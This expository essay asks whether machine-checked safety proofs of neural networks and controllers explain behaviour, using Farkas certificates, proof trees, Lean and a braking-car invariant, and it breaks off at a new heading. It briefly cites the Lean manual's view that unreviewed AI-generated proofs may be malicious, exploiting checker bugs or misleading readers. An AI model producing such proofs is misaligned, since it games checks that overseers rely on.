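# Whether a machine-checked safety proof counts as an explanation of AI behaviour

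## What is a machine-checked safety proof, and what does it contain?

A machine-checked safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never breaks a stated safety rule, written in enough detail for a computer program to confirm every step. Engineers have long used formal proof on hardware and security protocols, and over the past decade researchers have also applied it to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. A correct proof shows that the rule holds, but someone can confirm every line and still be unable to explain why the system acts as it does. How much that matters depends on what the proof contains and what that person wanted to know.

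### Networks, rules and checkers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Much verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Researchers call a ReLU active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A training program sets the weights from examples, so no engineer writes down what a given weight is for.

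Programs produced this way can fail unexpectedly. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of methods for certifying neural networks, shows a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. More testing cannot rule out such failures, because nobody can try every picture. A proof can cover every picture at once, provided someone first writes down exactly what it should prove.

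That statement is the specification. For a network, it usually requires every input that meets one condition to produce an output that meets another. A specification for the traffic light might require the answer "red" for every image that differs from one given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel. It would not cover red lights in general, which nobody knows how to define in a formula.

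A proof is always about an abstract model, which is a mathematical description of the system and, where the rule concerns events in the world, of its surroundings. For a network on its own, the model is the function that the weights define, usually in exact real arithmetic. For a network that flies an aircraft, the model also needs equations of motion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verification tools, describes a test problem of this kind, in which a second small network, trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor drone, stands in for the drone. Proofs about systems that run indefinitely often use an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If no state that satisfies the invariant is dangerous, the system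 never reaches a dangerous state.

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given system. It is sound if the property holds whenever it reports "proved", and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict rather than stopping without one. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and large programs have bugs. Some verifiers therefore also output a certificate, which is data that a separate and much simpler program, the proof checker, can use to confirm the verdict without repeating the search. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifying a whole verifier is usually infeasible, but with certificates only the checker needs verifying. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, a 1990s scheme in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof of its safety. The receiving computer checks the proof before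 running the program, so it does not need to trust the supplier, as *BlockCert* (2025) points out in applying the idea to pieces of language models.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Its most ambitious product is a mechanistic explanation, an account of the model's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour. Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish interpretability from explainability, the study of why a network made a particular prediction, though they note that many writers use the two words interchangeably. Many explainability methods score each input feature, such as a pixel, by how much it contributed to the answer. Most such methods are heuristic, and a plausible account may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computes. A few methods find a set of features and prove that their values guarantee the decision,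 whatever values the remaining features take.

Philosophers of science commonly use "explanation" to mean an answer to a why-question. A proof can establish that a network's output never exceeds 1, but explaining why it never does means saying what that fact depends on. Why-questions also differ in scope. A person refused a loan wants to know why the system refused this application when it accepted a similar one, while an engineer may want to know why a controller never gives a certain command. A good answer for the engineer can be useless to the applicant. A safety proof is a natural candidate for answering the engineer's kind of question, and a very small network is enough to show how well it does.

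### A two-input example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

The specification is that y is at most 1.

The proof method that takes the least computation tracks the range of each quantity separately. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1, and by the same reasoning so does h2. Adding the two ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but too wide to prove the rule, whose limit is 1. It is too wide because the method treats the two units as unrelated, when they are never both positive.

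The verifier can fix this by considering two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the first unit passes its input through, so h1 = x1 − x2, and the second outputs h2 = 0. If x2 ≥ x1, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities, with no ReLUs, and the verifier has to show that these are incompatible with a violation, y > 1.

This uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear equations and inequalities. It states that a system has no solution exactly when you can multiply each equation and inequality by a suitable number and add the results to get a contradiction, such as 0 > 0. Equations can be multiplied by any number, but inequalities only by zero or a positive number, because a negative number would reverse them. The following multipliers work for the two-input network. A dash marks a fact that is not available in that case.

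| Fact | Multiplier when x1 ≥ x2 | Multiplier when x2 ≥ x1 |
|---|---|---|
| y − 1 > 0 (the supposed violation) | 1 | 1 |
| y − h1 − h2 = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h1 − x1 + x2 = 0 | −1 | – |
| h2 = 0 | −1 | – |
| h2 − x2 + x1 = 0 | – | −1 |
| h1 = 0 | – | −1 |
| 1 − x1 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 |

Written out for x1 ≥ x2, the sum is

(y − 1) − (y − h1 − h2) − (h1 − x1 + x2) − h2 + (1 − x1) + x2 = 0.

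Every term cancels, so the left side is 0 whatever the inputs are. Yet if y really exceeded 1, the left side would consist of one positive number, three zeros and two numbers that are at least zero, and the total would have to be positive. So no input with x1 ≥ x2 gives y > 1. The sum for x2 ≥ x1 is

(y − 1) − (y − h1 − h2) − (h2 − x2 + x1) − h1 + (1 − x2) + x1 = 0,

and it refutes the violation in the same way. The two cases together cover every input, which completes the proof. The certificate consists of one split and two columns of numbers. Finding the numbers may take ingenuity or a long search; checking them takes addition.

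The split is not necessary. Many verifiers replace a ReLU with a straight line that lies above it, a technique Kwiatkowska and Zhang call bound propagation. When the input b to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, that line is (b + 1)/2. This gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, and the two right-hand sides add up to 1. So the same statement has at least two proofs whose steps are quite different.

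Anyone who looks at the network for a minute can see that it computes the distance between two numbers, and that two numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart. This answers the "why never" question directly. It also applies to cases outside the specification. With inputs between 0 and 3, the output would be at most 3, and swapping the inputs would not change it. Neither proof contains the word "distance" or anything that corresponds to it.

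A careful reader can still learn something from the multipliers. When x1 ≥ x2, the only input limits with non-zero multipliers are x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0. These are therefore the limits that keep y down, and y reaches 1 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The one-line explanation, meanwhile, depends on the claim that the network computes a distance. Somebody has to check that claim, and the obvious way is to take the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x1 in turn.

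### What a real certificate contains

When a verifier finds an input that breaks the rule, anyone can confirm the error by running that input through the network. A verdict that no error exists needs a certificate, because it covers infinitely many inputs and no single run can confirm it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced certificates for such verdicts in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. To their knowledge, no existing neural network verifier could produce them.

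Complexity theory also helps explain the difference between the two verdicts. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, even for ReLU networks with simple bounds on inputs and outputs, so every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly. Isac and colleagues observe that if every "no" also had short evidence, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is a major open problem. Certificates of safety can therefore become very large, and work on shrinking them has begun, for example in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

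Verifiers also make errors in practice. In the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues report, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as either incorrect or missing its counterexample. The published figures don't separate the two. The winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, had one such result, and an unfinished prototype had 955. A wrong "safe" verdict can easily go uncounted, because the organisers reject it only if another tool produces a counterexample that holds up in a test run. α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 "safe" verdicts in the main track, and the rules didn't require a certificate for any of them, though the organisers name such a requirement as a longer-term goal. The strongest verifiers of 2026 therefore compete on verdicts alone, and the certificates come from a smaller line of research.

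Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that alternates between solving linear constraints and splitting cases on ReLUs. Its search forms a tree, and so does the certificate. Each inner node of this proof tree splits on one ReLU, with one branch for active and one for inactive. Each leaf is a combination of cases in which the linear constraints contradict each other, and it normally holds a Farkas vector, the list of multipliers that exposes the contradiction. The vector has multipliers only for the equations. The checker accounts for the variables' bounds by giving every variable its most favourable permitted value and confirming that the combined equation still cannot reach zero.

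Their own worked example has inputs x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. The network applies a ReLU to x1 − x2, multiplies the result by −2, applies a second ReLU and outputs what is left. The query asks whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, x1 − x2 cannot be above 0. A vector with a single non-zero entry picks out the equation that contradicts this, since x1 is at least 2 and x2 at most 1.
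- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which contradicts the required 0.25. The leaf simply names the variable whose bounds clash.
- If both are active, the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) combines the five equations into −2x1 + 2x2 − b2 = 0, where b2 is the input to the second ReLU and is at least 0 in this case. The left side can be at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never equal 0.

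The tree is correct but roundabout, because the network always outputs 0 on this region. There, x1 − x2 is at least 1, so the second ReLU's input is never above −2. Many other trees would prove the same verdict, and which one ends up in the certificate depends on the order in which the verifier happened to split.

Real proof trees also contain lemmas. A verifier repeatedly tightens its bounds on individual variables, and some of these steps rely on the shape of the ReLU and cannot be derived by linear combination. In the two-input network above, once the verifier has fixed the first unit as active, the second unit's input is at most 0. Its output is therefore also at most 0, and the verifier does not need a second split. The certificate records such a step as a lemma with its own small proof.

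A single run can make many thousands of bound changes that follow from linear combination, so Isac and colleagues keep only two vectors for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. They rewrite these vectors at every change in terms of the bounds that the query and the case splits supply. This saves a great deal of space but erases the steps by which the verifier reached each bound, so the finished certificate justifies the result but contains only part of the reasoning that produced it.

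Checking is simple by comparison. The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the query and that the branches at each split are the two phases of a real ReLU in the network. It then tests every lemma against a fixed list of permitted rules and recomputes the sum at every leaf. Isac and colleagues tried this on networks for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system. Marabou returned "no violation" for 113 of 180 queries, and the proof trees for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed at 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. A general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed all 77 cases, each in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right even though some of the certificates were wrong. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries.

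### Checkers that come with proofs of their own

The first Marabou checker was an ordinary C++ program, which raises the question of whether the checker itself is correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. In Imandra, one can prove theorems directly about the code that runs, rather than about a separate mathematical model of it.

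They proved the half of Farkas' lemma that a checker needs, which is that the constraints have no solution if suitable multipliers exist. The other half, that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, matters only to the verifier, which must find them. They also proved a version for strict inequalities. The two-input example requires this version because the sum there is exactly 0, so the contradiction depends on y > 1 being strict. Further theorems show that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every input, and that each of the eight kinds of lemma Marabou uses is valid. They left for future work the single theorem that would combine these results and guarantee that everything the checker accepts is true.

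The new checker computes with exact numbers, so rounding cannot corrupt a check, but this makes it slower. On 90 queries from a robot-navigation problem, it took about 106 seconds per proof on average, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose for ease of proof, and expect that better ones would help.

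Later proposals keep the exact arithmetic and look for checks that need less computation. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores multipliers as fractions and proves that contradictory constraints in d dimensions always have a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The two-input example fits this bound, with five variables and six multipliers in each case. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one vector grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. The result does not depend on the numerical tolerances of the solver that found the vector.

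Another gap arises because many verifiers cope with larger networks by first replacing the network with a simpler one, whose possible outputs should include all those of the original, and then verifying the replacement. A certificate for the simpler network applies to the original only if its outputs do include all of the original's. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the certificate into a proof that the simpler network obeys the rule and a proof that this condition holds. Existing tools could already produce the first kind of proof. Elboher and colleagues contributed the first method for producing the second, and describe their work as preliminary.

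### Certificates and proofs in Lean

A Farkas certificate is a table of numbers attached to a tree. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author instead writes definitions, states a theorem and builds a proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The steps can be about anything the author can define, and the author can choose which intermediate facts to state and name.

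For the two-input network, an author could first prove in Lean that y equals |x1 − x2| and then derive y ≤ 1, which would give a machine-checked proof that follows the one-line explanation. The author could instead use an automatic procedure that splits the cases, finds multipliers and never mentions distance. The kernel would accept either proof because it checks only validity. Proof assistants therefore allow explanatory structure that the certificate format of Isac and colleagues lacks, but the author decides whether to include it.

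Certificates and proof assistants can also work together. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks inside Lean and treats outside solvers as untrusted sources of certificates. The goal is to prove that if the checker returns "true" for network G, property Φ and certificate C, then Φ holds of the function that G computes. Given such a theorem, an accepted certificate becomes part of a Lean proof, though its table of numbers is as hard to read as before.

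Results so far are modest. George and colleagues tested 30 queries about small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Interval bounds inside Lean, the method that produced only y ≤ 2 above, proved none of them, and sharper linear bounds inside Lean proved 6. An outside solver found candidate bounds for 13, but these count as proved only once Lean has replayed them.

### What acceptance establishes, and what it leaves to trust

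If a sound checker accepts the proof, then no input in the stated region breaks the stated rule, including inputs nobody thought to test. This applies to the network as the query describes it, with the arithmetic that the query assumes. It holds even if the verifier that produced the certificate is faulty or hostile, because a sound checker won't accept a false claim. Rejection is much weaker evidence, as the 77 failed leaves in the ACAS Xu experiment show, because a true claim can come with a faulty proof.

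Readers must still trust the checker, along with the compiler and hardware that run it. Of the parts that require trust, this is the one researchers have done most to shrink. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. It treats the check marks in Lean's editor as sufficient for everyday work, but recommends a separate tool called comparator for anything possibly malicious.

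Applying the proof of a query to the network in use requires further assumptions. In Isac and colleagues' experiments, Marabou simplified each query before producing a proof, and the certificates did not cover that step. George and colleagues list other ways the network in use can differ from the one in the proof: export between file formats, a different convention for padding the edges of an image, the rounding of numbers, and the fast graphics-card code that performs the computation. They explicitly assume agreement with the graphics-card code because Lean's kernel has no access to what that code does.

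No checker can supply the specification. The Lean reference manual states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant. Suppose the engineer who wrote the two-input specification had overlooked that one sensor reports values up to 2. The checker would still accept the same certificate, even though the network could output 2.

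## Can a proof show that a system is safe without showing why?

Aristotle held that two demonstrations can be equally sound even if only one of them gives the reason for its conclusion. Many later philosophers kept that distinction but disagreed about what a demonstration must contain to give the reason. Their answers are easiest to compare on a system small enough to work through by hand, such as a car that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

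### The braking car

Let x be the car's position along a straight road in metres, v its speed in metres per second and m the position of the obstacle. When the car brakes, its speed falls at a constant rate B until it stops, and it never rolls backwards. The safety rule is x ≤ m. The following invariant proves it:

v² ≤ 2B(m − x)

While the car brakes, x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −B. The left side, v², therefore changes at the rate 2v × (−B) = −2Bv. On the right side only x varies, so that side also changes at the rate −2Bv. The gap between the two sides stays the same, so a car that satisfies the inequality when it starts to brake still satisfies it when it stops. Since v² is never negative, the right side can't be negative either, and because B is positive, x can't exceed m, which is the safety rule.

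Dividing the invariant by 2B turns it into a limit on the stopping distance, v²/2B. At v = 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², this distance is 400/10 = 40 m. A car that starts braking 40 m away stops exactly at the obstacle. If it starts braking at 39 m, it reaches the obstacle with v² = 400 − 390 = 10, a speed of about 3.2 m/s. Multiplying the invariant by half the car's mass shows, in physical terms, that the car's kinetic energy never exceeds the energy its brakes can remove over the distance left.

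A controller that drives the car must also decide when it may speed up. Suppose it chooses between braking and accelerating every T seconds, and that it accelerates at the rate A. It may accelerate only if the invariant will still hold T seconds later, which works out as

v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT) ≤ 2B(m − x).

With A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate for another half-second only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 m away. The car covers 10.25 m in that time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 44.1 m to stop. If the controller brakes whenever this condition fails, every cycle preserves the invariant and the car never hits the obstacle.

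### Laws, causes and unification

Modern debate about explanation begins with a 1948 model by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In this model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. Someone who follows the deduction sees that the fact was to be expected.

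If an explanation only had to be a valid deduction from laws, safety proofs would be very good explanations. Nothing meets the requirement of valid deduction better than a machine-checked proof, and the car's proof also uses laws, namely the equations of motion. A proof about a neural network alone fits less well, because its premises are arithmetic and one particular set of weights.

The best-known objection to the model uses a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction seems to explain the length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same laws, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with braking. An accident investigator who measures a 40 m skid mark and knows that B was 5 m/s² can deduce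 that the car was travelling at 20 m/s. This deduction is as valid as the safety proof and uses the same equation, but the skid mark does not explain the car's speed.

A valid deduction can also fail to explain its conclusion because it relies on an irrelevant premise. All table salt touched by a witch's wand dissolves in water, so one can validly deduce that a sample touched by the wand will dissolve, even though the wand has nothing to do with it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A proof checker accepts a valid certificate even if it contains a needless case split or an unused lemma.

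Salmon argued that explanations have to cite causes, and that the pole's height causes the shadow's length but not the reverse. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl similarly argue in *Causes and Explanations* that an account based on logical implication cannot capture the direction of ordinary explanations. James Woodward developed the causal view into a practical test. A factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome, so a good explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Oxygen helps explain a fire because cutting it off would put the fire out, while cutting off the nitrogen would not.

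The braking invariant does well on Woodward's test because it shows how the stopping distance changes with conditions. If a wet road halves B, the car needs 80 m to stop instead of 40 m. If the speed doubles instead, it needs 160 m. The car's colour isn't in the formula and doesn't affect the distance. A table of Farkas multipliers does less well, though it can show which limits matter in a given case, as it did for the two-input network.

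One might object that a safety theorem concerns what cannot happen, and that impossibilities don't always have causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) gives the example of 23 strawberries, which nobody can divide equally among three friends. The reason is that 23 is not divisible by 3, which is not a cause. Part of the car's proof is similar, since no cause makes v² non-negative. Some philosophers, including Carl Craver, doubt that explanations without causes exist. If such explanations do exist, a proof about a network can explain its behaviour without describing any physical process, but something else must distinguish it from proofs that merely convince.

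On Philip Kitcher's unification account, science explains by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. The braking argument unifies a good deal, because the same comparison of energy with braking distance covers trains and lifts. Certificates appear to unify even more, because one pattern (split on a ReLU, multiply, add, find a contradiction) covers both collision avoidance and handwriting recognition. But Kitcher also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict the arguments that fit them. The certificate pattern is loose because it contains nothing about aircraft or handwriting.

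Stringency is probably not enough to save the theory. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu applied the theory to three ways of proving theorems about real closed fields, which are number systems that share the basic algebra of the real numbers. The results contradicted the judgments of mathematicians who work on these fields. Jamie Tappenden says of such cases that the quality of the patterns matters as well as their number. That seems right for safety proofs too, but it leaves open what makes a pattern good.

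### Explanatory proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians also care whether a proof shows why a theorem is true, and they often look for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, illustrates the difference with the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A few lines of algebra prove this without showing why the sums are squares. Drawing the numbers as dots does show why. Three dots fit around two sides of a single dot to make a 2-by-2 square, five more make it 3 by 3, and each further odd number is exactly the number of dots required for the next border.

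Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises the objects in the theorem and distinguishes them from related objects. Varying that property should turn the proof into a proof of a related theorem. The braking proof passes this test. Suppose the obstacle is another car, which starts braking at the same moment and equally hard, from a lower speed w. The same reasoning, with the same rates of change, gives the condition v² − w² ≤ 2B × (distance between the cars). At 20 m/s behind a car doing 15 m/s, the distance has to be at least 17.5 m. A list of multipliers is much harder to adapt, because after a change to the weights the old list may no longer prove anything, and the verifier has to search again.

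Critics have found Steiner's account too vague to apply widely, since he never defined what counts as a family of relatives. Marc Lange also objects that people can recognise an explanatory proof from its own details, without considering what else they could prove in the same way. On Lange's account, an explanatory proof traces a striking feature of the result to a similar feature of the set-up. For instance, if a polynomial with real coefficients has the root 2 + 3i, it also has the root 2 − 3i. Algebraic manipulation can prove this, but Lange says the reason is that the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same when −i replaces i throughout.

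The striking feature of a safety theorem is usually that the same verdict holds in infinitely many situations. By Lange's standard, an explanation should identify something those situations share. A proof by exhaustion tends not to do this, because it handles each case separately. D'Alessandro says that nobody who asks why metals conduct electricity wants to hear that gold does, silver does and copper does. Mark Colyvan objects that such proofs often give different reasons for different cases, which makes the theorem look like an accident.

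The braking car shows how much a safety proof can leave out. Suppose the specification covers cars that start braking at any speed up to 20 m/s, at least 41 m from the obstacle, with B fixed at 5 m/s². A verifier could divide the speeds into 2,000 bands, each 0.01 m/s wide. For each band it could step the motion forward in short intervals, keep an upper bound on the distance covered, and confirm that the total stays below 41 m. This would be a correct proof with 2,000 cases, but an engineer would have to run the verifier again to find out what happens if B drops to 4 m/s², when the car needs 50 m and the rule fails. A patient reader might notice from the table of results that the distance is about 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s, and guess that it grows with the square of the speed, but the reader would then have supplied the explanation.

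Real certificates are longer still: Isac and colleagues' proof trees for ACAS Xu averaged about 13,000 leaves.

Mathematicians met the same problem with the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can check it themselves, and nobody could do that with the computer's part. He argued that Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their deduction with the result of an experiment. Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, and that nobody rejects a proof because students find it too hard.

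Tymoczko worried partly about errors, and proof checkers have since largely settled that worry, including for the four colour theorem, but they have done little to help people understand why a theorem is true. Paul Seymour, a leading graph theorist, wrote in 2016 that the computer proof was still unsatisfying because it does not show what about flat maps makes four colours enough. The philosopher Alan Baker calls the proof "very unexplanatory" because, by his count, it has 1,476 sub-cases.

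Sometimes, though, a long list of cases may be the only explanation. Lange holds that asking why a theorem is true makes sense only if the result has some noteworthy feature. A trained network might stay below its limit for one reason in one region of its inputs and for an unrelated reason in the next, and a proof that gave a single reason would then be wrong. D'Alessandro thinks Lange goes too far, because some facts look coincidental until somebody discovers the deep reason behind them. A certificate with thousands of cases does not settle whether the network stays below its limit for thousands of separate reasons or for one reason that the verifier had no way to express.

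### What a certifier can learn from a proof

In *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mitsch (2022) makes the best case for proofs as explanations. Certifiers, who decide whether a car, aircraft or robot may go into service, need to examine the reasons behind a safety claim. Mitsch argues that formal proofs already contain those reasons, in the form of invariants, contracts and winning strategies.

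In KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, the rule for repeated actions has three premises. For the braking car they are:

- The starting conditions imply the invariant.
- One control cycle, including the motion that follows the controller's decision, preserves it.
- The invariant implies that the car has not passed the obstacle.

A certifier can question each of these separately, using ordinary engineering knowledge. Mitsch adds that KeYmaera X lets people try different invariants within one proof to see how each could strengthen the safety argument.

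A contract records what one component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The car's controller guarantees to brake in time, provided the brakes deliver at least B. If a test finds only 4 m/s² where the proof assumed 5, the contract shows which assumption failed and which conclusions depended on it. In one of Mitsch's examples, a robot moves among other moving agents. Its contract relies only on the region that another agent could reach within a limited time, so the proof does not need a detailed model of the other agents.

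Winning strategies come from proofs that treat safety as a game against an uncooperative environment. The proof must give a safe response to whatever the environment does, and a person can read these responses as instructions. Mitsch cites work on aircraft collision avoidance in which the strategy is to climb with at least a certain upward acceleration when the intruder is in one region and to descend when it is in another. For the car, the strategy is to accelerate only when the longer distance condition holds and otherwise to brake.

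Proofs in KeYmaera X also come at several levels of detail. A certifier can see the whole loop argument as one step, then expand that step into simpler rules and eventually into axioms. Mitsch concedes that the full record, called the proof term, is so large and so poorly structured for reading that it is mainly useful for checking. The explanation therefore lies in the invariant, contract or strategy that somebody chose to state. These make up a small part of the proof, and a different proof of the same theorem might contain none of them.

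Mitsch's paper gives a conceptual argument and reports no trial with certifiers. Such a trial would matter a great deal if Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos are right that a proof is explanatory exactly when it produces understanding in its readers. On their view, the same proof can explain a theorem to an expert but not to a novice.

### The objection from induction

An invariant proof is a proof by induction. The base case covers the starting conditions, and the inductive step covers the control cycle. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, argues that such proofs generally do not explain what they prove. If that is true of the proof about the braking car, Mitsch's argument loses its main example.

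Lange's argument uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the first n natural numbers. The usual proof checks the formula for n = 1 and shows that if it holds for any number k, it also holds for k + 1. A proof could also start at n = 5, where the sum is 15, and show that if the formula holds for k, it holds for both k + 1 and k − 1. The two proofs differ only in where they start, so Lange concludes that if either explains the formula, both do. The case n = 1 would then help to explain the case n = 5 in the usual proof, while n = 5 would help to explain n = 1 in the other. Two facts cannot help to explain each other, so neither proof explains the formula.

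Lange writes about numbers, but the same circle arises for the car. The quantity v² + 2Bx stays constant while the car brakes and increases while it accelerates. So if the invariant holds at the end of a control cycle, it also held at the beginning. Someone who found it true at the fifth cycle could prove it for every earlier and later cycle.

Several philosophers have rejected the argument as applied to numbers. Baker denies that the two proofs are equally explanatory. According to D'Alessandro, Baker argues that the proof starting at 5 is more disjunctive, because it needs separate upward and downward parts, and so may be less explanatory. This reply relies on the same quality that Baker finds lacking in the four colour proof, so it supports short inductions but counts against long case splits. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, accepts that the two proofs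 are equally explanatory but treats them as two presentations of a single explanation, which removes the circularity.

Miguel Hoeltje, Benjamin Schnieder and Alex Steinberg question a different step. The usual proof uses n = 1 to explain why the formula holds for all numbers. They deny that a general truth must also explain each of its instances. Lange had anticipated this objection with an example from physics. Coulomb's law explains why the electric field around a long charged wire follows a certain formula, and in doing so explains the field's strength at any particular distance.

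Lange's paper leaves open a simpler reply in the case of the car. Lange allows in a footnote that inductions may explain if the number 1 is somehow prior to the other numbers, but doubts that it is. A car's first control cycle, however, is prior to its fifth, because it happens earlier and helps cause the fifth. Reasoning backwards from the fifth cycle, like working out the speed from the skid mark, is valid but runs against the direction of causation. Any system that develops in time therefore lacks the symmetry that Lange's argument depends on.

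In the same footnote, Lange also concedes that the inductive step alone might explain why a property holds either for all numbers or for none. A certifier who asks why a safe car never becomes unsafe is asking nearly the same question, and the answer is that v² and 2B(m − x) decrease at the same rate while the car brakes.

This does not make every invariant explanatory. The set of all states that a system can reach is also an invariant, because the system starts in it and never leaves it. If a tool printed that set for the car as thousands of permitted combinations of speed and position, the three premises of the loop rule would still hold and the proof would still be valid, but the reader would understand why the car is safe no better than with the 2,000 speed bands.

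### Finding what safety depends on

In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) are less positive about invariants than Mitsch is. They list inductive invariants among the certificates that provide only "rudimentary understanding" of why a system works. With a verifier's verdict, people know that a system meets its specification and have a justification for believing it. Baier and colleagues argue that people also need to know which causes lead to which effects to understand why, and they survey methods for finding this out.

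Most of these methods build on Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which sets three conditions for an event to count as a cause of an outcome. First, the event and the outcome must both occur. Second, some change to the event, possibly combined with other changes, would have prevented the outcome. Third, no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Verification engineers were already using a simple version of this idea, called coverage. They take a system that satisfies its specification, alter one detail, and run the verifier again. If the altered system fails, then meeting the specification depends on that detail. Because coverage changes only one detail at a time, it can miss a detail that has a backup elsewhere in the system.

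Suppose the car has one obstacle sensor and two brake circuits, either of which can stop the car in time. The car becomes unsafe if the sensor is disabled but stays safe if only one brake circuit is disabled, so neither circuit matters according to coverage. Under the fuller definition, both circuits are causes, since each becomes essential when the other is disabled.

Two further measures quantify this. Hana Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the component makes a difference. To calculate the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, we add the components one at a time, in every possible order. Each component's value is the share of orders in which adding it makes the car safe.

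| Component | Unsafe if it alone fails? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensor | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Brake circuit A | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Brake circuit B | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The numbers differ because the degree of responsibility depends on how close a component is to being critical, while the Shapley value depends on how often adding it changes the outcome. An engineer can use either measure to find out which parts the car's safety depends on and how much, which the invariant does not show. Neither measure includes the stopping distance or explains why one working circuit is enough, so an engineer who also wants to know that needs the proof as well as the causal analysis.

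Much of the work that Baier and colleagues survey explains failures, for example by finding the steps in a counterexample that led to the violation. Methods that consider in advance everything a system might do suit certification better, but they can require a lot of computation. One such method uses the Shapley value to measure how much each state of a system matters to a specification about its behaviour over time. For specifications in linear temporal logic, a standard language for such properties, even deciding whether a state matters at all takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

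## What does interpretability supply that a proof lacks, and the reverse?

The causal methods that Baier and colleagues survey suit systems whose parts have known functions, such as a sensor or a brake circuit. Nobody assigned functions to the units of a trained network, so interpretability researchers have to work out what each one does, and they can get it wrong. A machine-checked proof avoids that risk because it need not include any claim about what the units do, but for the same reason a reader can learn little from it.

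### Two accounts of one small network

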